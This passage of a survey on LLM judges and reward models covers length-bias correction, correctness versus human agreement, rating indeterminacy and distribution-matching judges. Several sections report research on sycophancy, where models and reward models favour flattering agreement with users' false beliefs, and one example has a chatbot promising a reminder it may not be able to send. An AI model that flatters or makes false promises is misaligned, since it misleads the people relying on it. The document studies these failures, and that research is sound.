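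The model that writes the criteria sees both responses, so it can produce criteria that justify a verdict without explaining why people reached it. The rule against headings, for example, fits the losing summary so closely that it may have been written to justify the verdict. The filter checks criteria only against the label, so it will keep bad criteria that reproduce a wrong label. Some of the labels in the source data also come from AI models, so high accuracy here does not purely measure agreement with people.

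### Training a reward model, and what bad labels do to it

Training can also change the evaluator's parameters. Tamber and colleagues trained three small language models on 1,150 of their scenarios to predict annotators' preferences and leak labels. On the 200 held-out scenarios, the models' accuracy at predicting the preferred message (or a tie) rose from 43–52% to 77–83%. These models need no human comments on a new scenario, unlike the judges that are given annotations.

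This dataset is small compared with the tens of thousands of votes that Driss and colleagues used for general chat, but a narrow task probably needs fewer labels. A label can also carry more information than a simple choice. Many annotators say whether a response is slightly, clearly or significantly better, but the standard Bradley–Terry loss doesn't use the degree of preference.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, use this information by learning a set of thresholds together with the scores. On a seven-point scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", six thresholds divide the possible gaps between two scores into seven ranges. If a label's range runs from a to b, its probability is

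P(label) = sigmoid(b − gap) − sigmoid(a − gap)

For example, if "slightly better" covers the range from 0.5 to 1.5, a score gap of 1 gives that label a probability of about 24%. Training adjusts the scores and the thresholds together to make the annotators' labels as probable as possible.

The model predicted the exact label for 30% of 448 held-out pairs and came within one level for 73%. Its average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with Llama as the base model, compared with 80.2% for the best of three simpler ways of using graded labels. But one of the simpler methods did better when the base model was Mistral or Zephyr and the training data was the same.

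Afsharrad and colleagues also deliberately corrupted the training labels. In one test, they moved between 25% and 100% of the labels by one level. Average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, about the same as with the original labels. Moving a label by one level usually leaves the same response ahead, and the thresholds can adapt to annotators who are consistently too mild or too harsh.

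In the other test, they replaced labels at random. Replacing 25% did no measurable harm, and the model still learned something useful with 50% replaced. Replacing a quarter of the labels reverses only about 11% of the pairs, because a random label on a seven-point scale favors the wrong response three times in seven.

Sprejer and colleagues saw a different pattern with simulated raters. Random noise did limited damage, but the network explained less than 40% of the variation once half the raters had a consistent distortion, such as avoiding extreme scores. The two results are compatible because Sprejer and colleagues tested whether the network predicted the right number, which a compressed scale makes harder, while RewardBench only tests which response scores higher.

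Neither experiment covers mistakes that annotators share, such as favoring wrong answers that sound confident. A reward model would learn these mistakes as readily as valid preferences.

### Why comparisons alone cannot remove a length bias

Many evaluators favor long or elaborate responses. An obvious correction is to add a term for length to the Bradley–Terry model, estimate its strength, and then rank the responses by what is left:

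log-odds that A wins = (quality of A − quality of B) + c × (length of A − length of B) + position effect

The number c is supposed to measure the judge's length bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons cannot determine it. Say A is one unit longer than B, there is no position effect, and the judge picks A 73% of the time, which means log-odds of 1. At least three explanations fit equally well:

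| Quality of A minus quality of B | Length bias c | Log-odds that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (A is better) | 0 | 1 |
| 0 (equally good) | 1 | 1 |
| −1 (B is better) | 2 | 1 |

Adding more responses does not help estimate c, the coefficient on length, because the predictions stay the same if every response's quality goes up by some number times its length and c goes down by that number. Xu and colleagues confirmed this with 48 sets of real verdicts, in which 26 times as many comparisons gave no extra information about c. Position bias doesn't have this problem, because researchers can show the same two responses in both orders, whereas each response has only one length.

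In practice, the fitting procedure still returns a value for c because it assumes that quality and length are unrelated. It treats any apparent quality that correlates with length as bias. This correction works if the assumption is true, but otherwise it removes real quality.

Both outcomes occurred in the experiments. On SummEval, people tended to give longer summaries higher scores. Xu and colleagues measured the share of an article's best summaries that appeared at the top of the evaluator's ranking, and the correction lowered it from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, a collection of chatbot answers, the corresponding share fell from 0.58 to 0.52, but Nectar's reference rankings come from GPT-4, so that result is not direct evidence about people.

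On some of LLMBar's deliberately misleading pairs, correcting GPT-4o-mini's judgments for length and formatting raised agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86%. Before the correction, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer response in 40% of these pairs, although the longer response was better in only 13%. But the researchers fitted this correction using human labels, which supplied the information that the comparisons lacked. On LLMBar's ordinary pairs, where the judge had no length bias, agreement hardly changed.

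A developer can therefore collect some trusted labels and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. In simulated decisions on 60 sets of responses, a test with ten labels avoided every harmful correction but allowed only 34% of the useful ones, where length was a false signal. With forty labels, it allowed 59%.

Another solution is to write the same content in a short and a long version and have the judge compare them. If the two versions are equally good, any preference between them reveals the bias c, but someone still has to decide that they are equally good. Xu and colleagues could assume so because their long versions added only empty phrases. If the additions were explanations that readers find helpful, the correction would remove something people want.

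The problem is also smaller for stronger judges. In a controlled test where length was irrelevant to quality, the correction helped five cheaper judges considerably, while most of the leading models found all the best answers without it. Some of those leading models were tested on only one to three sets of answers, so they may have biases that the test missed.

### Learning the habits of a few annotators

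A method that learns from very few labels can quickly pick up one annotator's habits. In a medical task that van den Burg and colleagues used, a single nurse had classified responses to health questions. The AI judges often chose "non-serious" where the nurse had chosen "not medical". Changing the first label to the second raised accuracy from 6–11% to 68–80%, and one or two examples per category gave most of the gain.

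Perhaps the judges had misunderstood the categories and the nurse's labels corrected them, or perhaps another nurse would have agreed with the judges. We can't tell which is true from held-out accuracy, because the same nurse labeled the held-out responses. Finding out requires labels from people whose judgments weren't used in the fitting.

Two of the experiments come close to such a test. Janusko and colleagues tried their toxicity judges on ToxiGen, a separate collection of statements with its own human ratings. Tuning improved agreement for all four models, so the judges had learned more than one group's habits. The best reached an alpha of 0.62, although agreement remained poor for the smaller ones. Because the statements were also very different from shopping conversations, we can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement came from the change of annotators. In the PrivacyAlign test,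 crowd workers wrote the annotations and the researchers supplied the reference labels, so the gain also carried over from one group to another, though the sample was small.

Averaging scores from more annotators reduces the influence of any one person but can hide real conflicts. When Sprejer and colleagues trained on the average score of all 14 characters instead of one character's score per response, the share of variation that their network explained rose from 58% to 69%. This was partly because averaging had removed the disagreements that made the scores hard to predict. Developers who want to keep those disagreements have to fit the label distribution or model annotators individually.

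## The case for correctness over agreement

All the methods above fit an evaluator to what people chose, including their mistakes. Critics of agreement think this is a serious problem, because people tend to reward responses that sound confident, look polished or tell them they are right. Where someone can check an answer, these critics want the evaluator to predict the result of the check.

Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain a right answer and a wrong one, and human annotators pick the right answer in 800 of them. An evaluator that copies the annotators perfectly has 100% agreement with them but makes 200 mistakes, while one that is always right has only 80% agreement. Ranking evaluators by agreement therefore puts the less accurate one first.

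*JudgeBench* argues that a judge should first consider whether a response does what the user asked, then whether it is correct, and only then whether people would like its style. If the question is "What is the capital of Spain?", "Barcelona" is a better response than "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't address the question. "Madrid" is better than "Barcelona", however well the wrong answer is written. On this view, people can judge style and instruction-following fairly easily, but they can't reliably judge correctness when the question is hard and time is short.

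### What annotators miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) investigated what influences a text's overall rating. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked the texts for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request or stating something false. Refusals lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect.

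People may not care much about facts, or they may not notice the errors. The error labels also came from crowdworkers, who agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a chance-corrected measure) than about refusals (0.94). Unreliable labels weaken any measured relationship, so this result probably understates how much people mind the factual errors they notice.

To see what affects whether people spot errors, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write assertively or cautiously, and in complex or simple language. They also checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive responses and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Complex language did not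 significantly change the crowdworkers' estimates.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68). That alone doesn't prove bias, because better responses may be more assertive. The comparison with the researchers' labels is stronger evidence, although the researchers acknowledge that these labels aren't strictly unbiased.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied sycophancy, where a model seeks people's approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with their mistakes. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, then used the features to predict which response people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about 6%, and people also favored truthful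 responses.

They then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For each of 266 misconceptions, a user stated the false belief and asked for a comment. The reward model scored a sycophantic response higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic one higher 45% of the time.

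Some of the 95% preference was probably for fuller, better-written responses rather than for sycophancy. The bare corrections gave no details, while each sycophantic response was the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by another reward model. The 45% figure is more worrying because both responses gave reasons for their answer.

Sharma and colleagues also asked five crowdworkers per misconception to choose between the sycophantic response and the explained correction, without the internet or other ways to check facts. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The false beliefs were someone else's, so the experiment tested whether people fall for a persuasive falsehood rather than whether they enjoy being agreed with. The problem could be worse on sites like Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions.

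Such mistakes matter when an evaluator chooses among many responses. The researchers generated 4,096 responses to each misconception, all meant to be sycophantic, and had the reward model pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, its choice was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal evaluator that always prefers a truthful response. Human judgments may not explain all of this, because the reward model learned from both human and AI judgments. It also chose truthful responses more often when the researchers added a request for truthfulness to the conversation, so it could do better than it did by default.

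More recent evidence suggests that preference data reward confidence more than sycophancy, and correctness more than either. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 AI judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 datasets on 87 qualities. They then calculated how often the response with more of a given quality was also the one that the dataset labeled as better:

| Quality | Match with the dataset's label |
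|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 78.8% |
| Factual accuracy | 73.7% |
| Confidence | 65.2% |
| Assertiveness | 64.9% |
| Sycophancy | 51.8% |

These figures leave out comparisons in which a judge's answer was unclear or depended on the order of the responses. The labels come from people, AI models and answer keys, and AI judges decided which response was more sycophantic or more correct. The table therefore doesn't rule out the biases found in 2023, but it suggests that fitting an evaluator to typical preference data teaches it a good deal about correctness.

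### Turning known answers into a test for judges

To measure correctness directly, *JudgeBench* uses questions with known answers, including college-level exam questions, logic puzzles, competition math and coding problems. GPT-4o answers each question several times, and a program checks the results. *JudgeBench* drops any question that GPT-4o always gets right or always gets wrong, and pairs a right answer with a wrong one for each of the rest. The judge has to pick the right answer in each pair. The final set has 350 pairs.

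Using one model for both answers keeps their style similar, so a judge can't learn that one model is usually better or favor text that resembles its own. It also makes the wrong answers plausible. GPT-4o had answered each question in the set correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, and the designers expected a model with such mixed results to have trouble telling its correct answers from its wrong ones.

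With a simple prompt, GPT-4o picked the correct answer in 50.9% of the pairs. When the prompt told it to work out its own answer first, it picked correctly in 56.6%, close to the 54.6% of questions it could solve when asked directly.

The scoring is strict, however. Each judge reads every pair in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. The paper treats 50% as random guessing, but a judge that flipped a coin at each reading would score only about 25%. Random guessing would score 50% only if the judge kept the same guess for both readings. GPT-4o's score may therefore reflect correct choices on some pairs and inconsistent choices on many others, rather than an inability to identify any of the right answers.

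The set was also especially hard for GPT-4o because it had written all the answers. To test how much this mattered, the researchers built 270 pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's answers but 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored 53.9% on Claude's answers, slightly lower than on its own answers, so having written the answers can't fully explain its poor result.

Reward models scored between 59% and 64%, and for them chance is 50%. They had learned something about correctness from preference data, but not enough to be reliable on hard questions. Models that reason at length before answering did best. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 80.9% at its highest setting, which showed that the difficulty wasn't inherent in judging.

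### Current judges on answer keys and human votes

Since then, judges have become much better at finding the correct answer, but they still often disagree with human voters. Cao and colleagues tested their 21 judges on pairs from *JudgeBench* and from Arena-Expert, a collection of human choices published by Arena. (Despite its name, it isn't clear that the voters were experts.) The table shows the four judges that did best on the first test, followed by the average of all 21:

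| Judge | *JudgeBench*: own verdict | *JudgeBench*: reweighted | Arena-Expert: own verdict | Arena-Expert: reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.5% | 80.5% | 59.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.9% | 87.0% | 63.3% | 61.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 89.6% | 75.3% | 62.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.3% | 77.3% | 66.4% | 63.5% |
| Average of 21 | 73.2% | 70.9% | 59.6% | 60.2% |

The "own verdict" columns give each judge's accuracy when asked simply to choose the better response. These results aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, because each judge gave its overall verdict in only one order. The samples are also small (154 pairs for the first test and 449 for the second), so differences of a few points between judges could be due to chance, but the gap between the two tests is far too large for that.

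The "reweighted" columns don't show the same judge after more training. Cao and colleagues ignored its overall verdict and used its separate comparisons on the 87 qualities. Each comparison counts as +1 if response A has more of the quality, −1 if B has more, and 0 if the judge's answer was unclear or changed with the order. The probability that A is better is then

P(A is better) = sigmoid(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

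where the d's are the comparisons and b is a constant. The weights w come from three-quarters of the dataset's labels, and the accuracy is measured on the rest. For example, say A is more correct and B is more concise. With b at zero and weights of 1.5 for correctness and 0.5 for conciseness, A has a 73% chance of being better. With weights of 0.3 and 0.8, its chance falls to 38%, although the judge's view of the two responses hasn't changed.

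Fitting to human taste can't explain Kimi K3's drop from 93.5% to 80.5%, because the weights came from the answer key. When a strong judge works through a problem, its verdict probably contains information that a weighted sum of general qualities loses. Estimating 87 weights from only 463 pairs probably also contributed to the drop. The same procedure improved some weak judges, such as a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which rose from 50.6% to 66.9%.

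Reweighting should help most when a judge assesses the responses accurately but weighs the criteria wrongly. That may be why it raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 78.5% on the human votes from MT-Bench. Accuracy barely changed on Arena-Expert, so a fixed set of wrong weights doesn't seem to explain why judges match these voters so poorly. Priorities may vary between voters or requests, voters may choose inconsistently, or they may have picked wrong answers that the judges rejected. The data can't separate these explanations, so the low scores on Arena-Expert don't prove that the judges are right and the voters wrong.

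### How much of the disagreement is taste?

Cao and colleagues call a judgment subjective only if it has no single objectively correct answer. Disagreement isn't enough, because one side may be wrong. They conclude that AI judges often agree on the qualities of two responses but weigh them differently. In one example, 19 judges compared two home workout routines. All 19 rated the second more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer rated the first more insightful, but the 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which was better.

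When two of the 21 judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 83.6% of their comparisons of individual qualities. This figure includes only comparisons in which both judges gave a clear answer that stayed the same when the responses swapped places. Without this filter, agreement was 68.5%, so the consensus is weaker than the first figure implies.

Agreement between judges is also weakest on some of the qualities that matter most here. When judges picked different winners, they agreed on which response was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which had the more correct final answer only 66.0% of the time and on which was more factually accurate only 64.2%, where chance would give 50%. Many disagreements that look like differences in taste are therefore partly disagreements about facts, and checking the facts could resolve them.

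A small study with seven people found cases of both kinds. When they compared two answers about choosing a stand mixer, they agreed on all three qualities they were asked about but split evenly on which answer was better, a disagreement no answer key could settle. In another case, a user asked for a reminder in 30 minutes to buy milk. One response explained that it had no sense of time and offered instructions for setting an alarm, while the other promised to send the reminder. Everyone agreed that the first was more open about its limitations, but four of the seven preferred the second. If the chatbot couldn't send reminders, those four preferred a false promise. The two responses alone don't show whether it could, so we can't tell from them whether the preference was a matter of taste.

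### Where checking runs out

The strongest objection to making correctness the target is that it applies to only some of what people ask for. Exam questions and coding contests have answer keys, but a request for a birthday speech doesn't. And if two responses are both correct, an evaluator that judges only correctness can't choose between them. *JudgeBench* would decide such cases by style, which again depends on human preferences.

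The strict order of priority is also awkward for long responses. It can rank a vague travel plan with no errors above a detailed one with a single wrong opening time, though most travelers would presumably want the detailed plan and a correction. To handle such cases, an evaluator needs to know how serious an error is, which again depends on what people care about.

Even when a question has a correct answer, responses have to be checked against it. The checking programs behind *JudgeBench* sometimes rejected correct answers because of their formatting. *JudgeBench* therefore also used GPT-4o-mini to check every answer and removed those on which the two checks disagreed. These checks cover only the final answer, so a response that reaches the right multiple-choice option through faulty reasoning can still count as the better one.

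Correctness is harder to certify for misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues took about half of their misconceptions from an existing test and a podcast that debunks health myths. GPT-4 generated the rest, which the researchers then examined, and they recommend more thorough fact-checking for a definitive study. A label of "correct" is thus also somebody's judgment, but others can overturn it with evidence.

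### Would better annotators close the gap?

A defender of agreement can reply that an evaluator should match people's considered judgment, not the judgment of hurried, unaided crowdworkers. Experts would catch more factual errors, and people with a search engine would fall for fewer misconceptions. On checkable questions, an evaluator that matched well-informed people would then give almost the same verdicts as one trained on the correct answers.

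This is plausible, but neither of the 2023 studies tested it. Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, examples and trained annotators could partly reduce the bias. Sharma and colleagues propose helping annotators or combining more people's choices. Combining choices works only if most people are right. If each of five people independently has a 60% chance of choosing the truthful response, their majority chooses it 68% of the time. On a misconception that fools most people, where each has, say, a 40% chance, the majority chooses it only 32% of the time.

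An AI assistant that helps annotators can also talk them out of a sound choice, as GPT-4 may have done in the MT-Bench study. Letting annotators verify an answer themselves, for example by running the code, seems safer than giving them an explanation they have to trust. But annotators are then mostly reporting the result of the check, so their labels measure correctness more than preference, as critics of agreement want.

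### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The existing evidence covers only parts of the question. When Driss and colleagues tested their Arena-trained reward model on math, science and coding, both the subject matter and the labels changed. Cao and colleagues fitted the same judges to human choices and to answer keys, but used different pairs of responses for each.

A better experiment would use the same pairs of responses throughout. Researchers could choose tasks with checkable answers where presentation also matters, such as explaining a medical result or fixing a program for a beginner. Each pair would get a quick vote from ordinary users, a preference from experts with time to check, and a separate label for correctness. Researchers would then train three evaluators from the same base model, one on each kind of label, and compare them on new pairs where the popular response is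 wrong.

If the evaluator trained on quick votes chose the wrong responses that people liked, the critics would be right that it inherits people's mistakes. If it mostly chose the correct ones, the voters' mistakes were probably random enough to cancel out in training, and agreement would be a safer target than the critics think. The evaluator trained on expert preferences would show whether better annotators are enough. The researchers should also test all three on pairs of correct responses, because an evaluator trained only on answer keys might be unable to predict which of two correct explanations a beginner would understand.

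## The case for reproducing the spread of human opinion

People often disagree about which of two correct explanations is better, and an answer key can't settle the disagreement. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer response A and 40 prefer B, a judge that always returns "A" matches the majority label, but its users can't tell that 40 annotators disagreed. Some researchers therefore want an evaluator to reproduce the label distribution, which here means reporting 60% for A and 40% for B.

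The split depends on who the annotators are. Suppose half of them come from a group that favors A by 90 to 10, and half from a group that favors B by 70 to 30. Together they favor A by 60 to 40, which describes neither group. A developer whose users all belong to the second group would want a judge that picks B. The target can therefore be the distribution in a stated population, or the answer of one group or one person.

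### When people find more than one answer reasonable

Annotators usually have to pick exactly one option, a format called *forced choice*. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this format hides part of what people think. For example, an annotator could consider both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable labels for an insult that may be a joke between friends. They call this *rating indeterminacy* and propose asking instead for a *response set*, which includes every option the annotator considers reasonable.

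In their model, three things shape the ratings that researchers see. People interpret the item differently, they make mistakes, and when they find several options reasonable, they have some habit for choosing among them. The model combines the three by matrix multiplication:

observed shares = F × E × θ

Here θ lists the share of people who would give each response set after careful thought. E contains the probabilities that a careless rater reports a different set, and F contains the probabilities of picking each option from a given set.

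For example, 100 people might read the possible joke, and two judges might each answer 100 times. To keep the example simple, nobody makes mistakes.

| | People | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Both are reasonable | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Choice of "toxic" when both are reasonable | 10% | 90% | – |
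| Forced choice of "toxic" | 16% | 64% | 10% |
| Response sets that include "toxic" | 70% | 70% | 10% |

Judge 1 finds the same labels reasonable as people do, but when both labels seem reasonable, it tends to choose "toxic" while people tend to choose "not toxic". Its most common label therefore differs from theirs. Judge 2 rarely treats "toxic" as a reasonable label, yet its most common label matches the human one. A developer who compared most common labels would choose Judge 2. Comparing label distributions would lead to the same choice, because Judge 2 chooses "toxic" 10% of the time, which is much closer to the human rate of 16% than Judge 1's 64% is.

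Mistakes change the example less. If 6 of the 60 people who would accept both labels overlook the toxic reading, the share choosing "toxic" when forced to pick one label falls from 16% to 15.4%.

The forced choices in the table don't determine the response sets. The same 16% would appear if 16 people found only "toxic" reasonable and 84 found only "not toxic" reasonable, but the share of people who accept "toxic" would then be 16% instead of 70%. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets only if the options cover every set a rater might want to give. On a yes-or-no question, it is enough to add "maybe" and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

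The developer still has to turn response sets into decisions, and does this by setting an explicit threshold. If a comment counts as toxic when at least half of the raters include "toxic" in their sets, people and Judge 1 both flag the comment in the table, but Judge 2 does not.

### The Civil Comments experiment

The first version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), tested how much this matters on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Guerdan and colleagues compared how often five judges would make the same decision as the human raters to allow or suppress a comment. The usual approach is to pick the judge with the highest agreement with majority labels, which in this test was Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

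The raters had made forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume what their response sets would have been. They used a number β, the probability that someone who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The table shows how often two of the judges made the same decision as people under different values of β:

| | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.4 |
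|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% | 66% | 68% | 55% | 42% |
| Mistral Small | 6% | 26% | 52% | 84% | 100% |

At β = 0.3, the judge chosen by standard validation matched people's decisions on 55% of comments, while Mistral Small matched them on 84%. This comparison is the basis for the claim that standard validation can select a judge that performs 34% worse than the best available, since 55 is about 34% less than 84.

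The table is better evidence that the assumption matters than that Mistral Small is a good judge. Mistral Small's result went from almost complete disagreement to complete agreement although people's answers had not changed. Guerdan and colleagues defend a β of 0.3 or more by noting that the judges' own corresponding values were 0.32 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.44 for Mistral Small, the two judges they considered closest to people. But the other three judges had values between 0.04 and 0.11, and none of these numbers measures what human raters would accept.

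The final version covers more ground, with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, and reports a largest loss of 31%. That is the worst of many comparisons, so a typical developer would lose less. Still, the notes in lguerdan/indeterminacy, the paper's code repository, describe such changes in the ranking of judges as common. In one example, the best judge, o3-mini, ranked only fourth when judges were measured against forced choices.

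Response sets would be useless if raters ticked every option to save effort. Guerdan and colleagues respond to this concern by arguing that forcing a choice only hides the uncertainty. They also expect response sets to be less work on yes-or-no questions, because raters no longer have to break ties, but possibly more work when there are many options. According to the repository, developers who already have forced-choice ratings need both kinds of rating for only about 100 items to estimate the response sets for the rest reasonably well.

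### Training a judge on the label distribution

A developer who accepts the label distribution as the target then has to train a judge to produce it. A language model assigns a probability to every next token, so the probabilities it gives to "A", "B" and "tie" already form a distribution. But this distribution usually puts far too much weight on one label. In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained judges to match their probabilities more closely to the shares of annotators who chose each label.

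Their main training loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how badly one distribution predicts another:

KL = sum over labels of (human share) × log(human share / judge's probability)

The KL divergence between the human and judge distributions is zero when the two match. If people divide 60 to 40 and a judge gives the two options 65% and 35%, the divergence is about 0.005. It rises to 0.56 if the judge gives 95% and 5%, and to 2.1 at 99.9% and 0.1%. All three judges would get full marks for matching the majority label.

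Chen and colleagues added a smaller term that rewards the majority label, because it made training more stable. They also shifted each human distribution slightly during training, in the direction that made the judge's current prediction look worst. Five annotators give only a rough estimate of what a larger group would say, and the shifts keep the judge from fitting that estimate too closely.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In SNLI and MNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two datasets are collections of rated summaries and chatbot answers. Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge's most probable label matched the majority label.

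| | KL before training | KL, trained on majority labels | KL, trained on distributions | Accuracy, trained on majority labels | Accuracy, trained on distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.08 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| MNLI | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| SummEval | 4.94 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| MT-Bench | 3.36 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 63.0% | 63.6% |

Learning the distribution barely reduced accuracy, so a developer can find out how contested an answer is and still predict the majority answer about as well. The gains were much larger on the sentence tasks, where every item had five annotators, than on MT-Bench, where some items had only one. In a separate test on MT-Bench, training on the distributions without the deliberate shifts gave a KL of 0.831, practically the same as the 0.833 from majority labels. That would be expected if many of the "distributions"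 were a single vote, because a single vote is the same as its majority label.

### Steering a frozen judge

Retraining a judge also changes how it behaves on other tasks, which the developer may want to use it for. *Human-Residual Steering*, by Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), leaves the model's parameters unchanged and modifies an intermediate step of its calculation. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which passes a long vector, the *hidden state*, to the next. Lyu and colleagues add a correction to this vector at one layer and let the remaining layers run as usual.

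They first look at training items, for which they have human ratings, and calculate the smallest correction that would make the judge's output match those ratings. These corrections turn out to have a lot in common, so a few directions account for most of them. A small linear function then learns how far to move along each direction for a new item:

new hidden state = old hidden state + α × V × a

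The columns of *V* are the directions, *a* holds the distance to move along each one, and *α* sets the overall strength. The function that calculates *a* uses only the hidden state and the judge's original rating probabilities, so a new item needs no human ratings.

For numerical ratings, the method learns from each annotator's rating separately. It can still learn a distribution, because the average penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the share of annotators who gave each rating. With only two possible ratings, the penalty is the squared difference between the predicted probability of one rating and the outcome, which is 1 if the annotator gave that rating and 0 otherwise. If 60% of annotators gave it, a prediction of 60% has an average penalty of 0.24, the lowest possible, while a prediction of 100% has an average penalty of 0.40.

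Lyu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of human ratings and measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the judge's distribution and the human one. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.83 for distributions with nothing in common. For Qwen2.5-7B, the averages were:

| | Average distance from human ratings |
|---|---|
| Original judge | 0.565 |
| Best method that only adjusts the output probabilities | 0.377 |
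| Human-Residual Steering | 0.352 |

Steering was closest to the human distribution on 13 of the 14 sets. But adjusting the output probabilities, a method similar to the remapping that van den Burg and colleagues used, achieved almost nine-tenths of the improvement. It also doesn't require the hidden states, which companies that sell access to their models generally don't provide. Retraining the judge as Chen and colleagues did gave a closer match than steering, but required adjusting about 88 times as many parameters.

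A distance of 0.352 is still large, since distributions of 60–40 and 95–5 are only 0.31 apart. Some of the remaining distance probably arises because a few human ratings can look very different from the population they came from. If the population divides 60 to 40 and only one person has rated the item, a judge that correctly predicts 60–40 will be at least 0.40 away from that rating.

### Reward models that represent disagreement

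A Bradley–Terry reward model already predicts how people will split between two responses, but it gives each response only one score, so it can't distinguish between different reasons for the split. When A and B have equal scores, it may be that nobody cares much which one they get, or that half of the people love A and hate B while the other half feel the opposite. In the second case, choosing either response would leave half of the people with something they hate.

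One remedy is to give each response a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, which describes how much people's opinions of it vary. As Chen and colleagues note, such models usually infer these numbers indirectly, from people's choices. If opinions follow bell curves and a person's opinion of A reveals nothing about their opinion of B, then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

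where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. The numerator is the average gap between the responses, and the denominator is how much the gap varies. If both equal 1, the model predicts that 84% of people will choose A, and it predicts the same if both equal 2. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation therefore leaves all the predictions unchanged. Comparisons can't show how much people disagree in absolute terms unless something else fixes the scale, such as ratings on which the annotators agree what each number means.

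Even with the scale fixed, a split vote can reflect either lasting disagreement between people or uncertainty within each person. If 10,000 people each vote once and 60% choose A, it may be that 60% would always choose A and 40% would always choose B, or that everyone is unsure and has a 60% chance of choosing A on any given day. To tell the two apart, researchers have to ask the same people more than once, and most preference data contain no such repetitions.

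Another remedy is to train a set of reward models whose votes match the shares of annotators. If 60% of people prefer A to B, then six models in a set of ten should score A higher. Such a set can represent patterns that a single score cannot. For instance, three equally large groups could rank three responses as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
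| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A single Bradley–Terry model fits this cycle best by giving each option in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. If the cycle comes from three equal groups, each with its own ranking, then three reward models, one for each group, can together reproduce all the shares exactly.

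But matching the shares doesn't guarantee that the models correspond to real groups. Half of a population might rank three responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so that every pair splits evenly. Every pair would also split evenly if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. B is nobody's favorite in the first population but is the favorite of half the second. A developer who has only pooled comparisons can't tell which population produced them without knowing which votes came from the same person.

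### Judges for particular people

Even a perfect forecast of the distribution is little help in predicting what a particular person wants. If 60% of people prefer response A and 40% prefer response B, a judge with no other information about them can do no better than to pick A for everyone, which is wrong for 40% of them. A judge given each person's preference could in principle be right every time. For a chatbot that serves one user at a time, information about that user's preference may be more useful than the overall split.

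One way to build such a judge is to give it a description of the person or some of their earlier choices. Another is to take a formula that weighs several qualities of a response, like the one Cao and colleagues fitted, and learn separate weights for each person, since one user might care more about brevity and another about detail. Twenty choices from a new user are far too few to estimate 87 weights, so a practical system would start with weights fitted to everyone and adjust them slightly based on the user's choices.

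Testing a personalized judge is also harder than testing an ordinary one. On most pairs of responses, nearly everyone prefers the same one, so an impersonal judge does just as well. The test therefore has to include pairs on which people disagree and compare the judge's verdict with the specific person's choice. Another language model asked to play that person may rely on a stereotype, so its choices can't substitute for the person's own.

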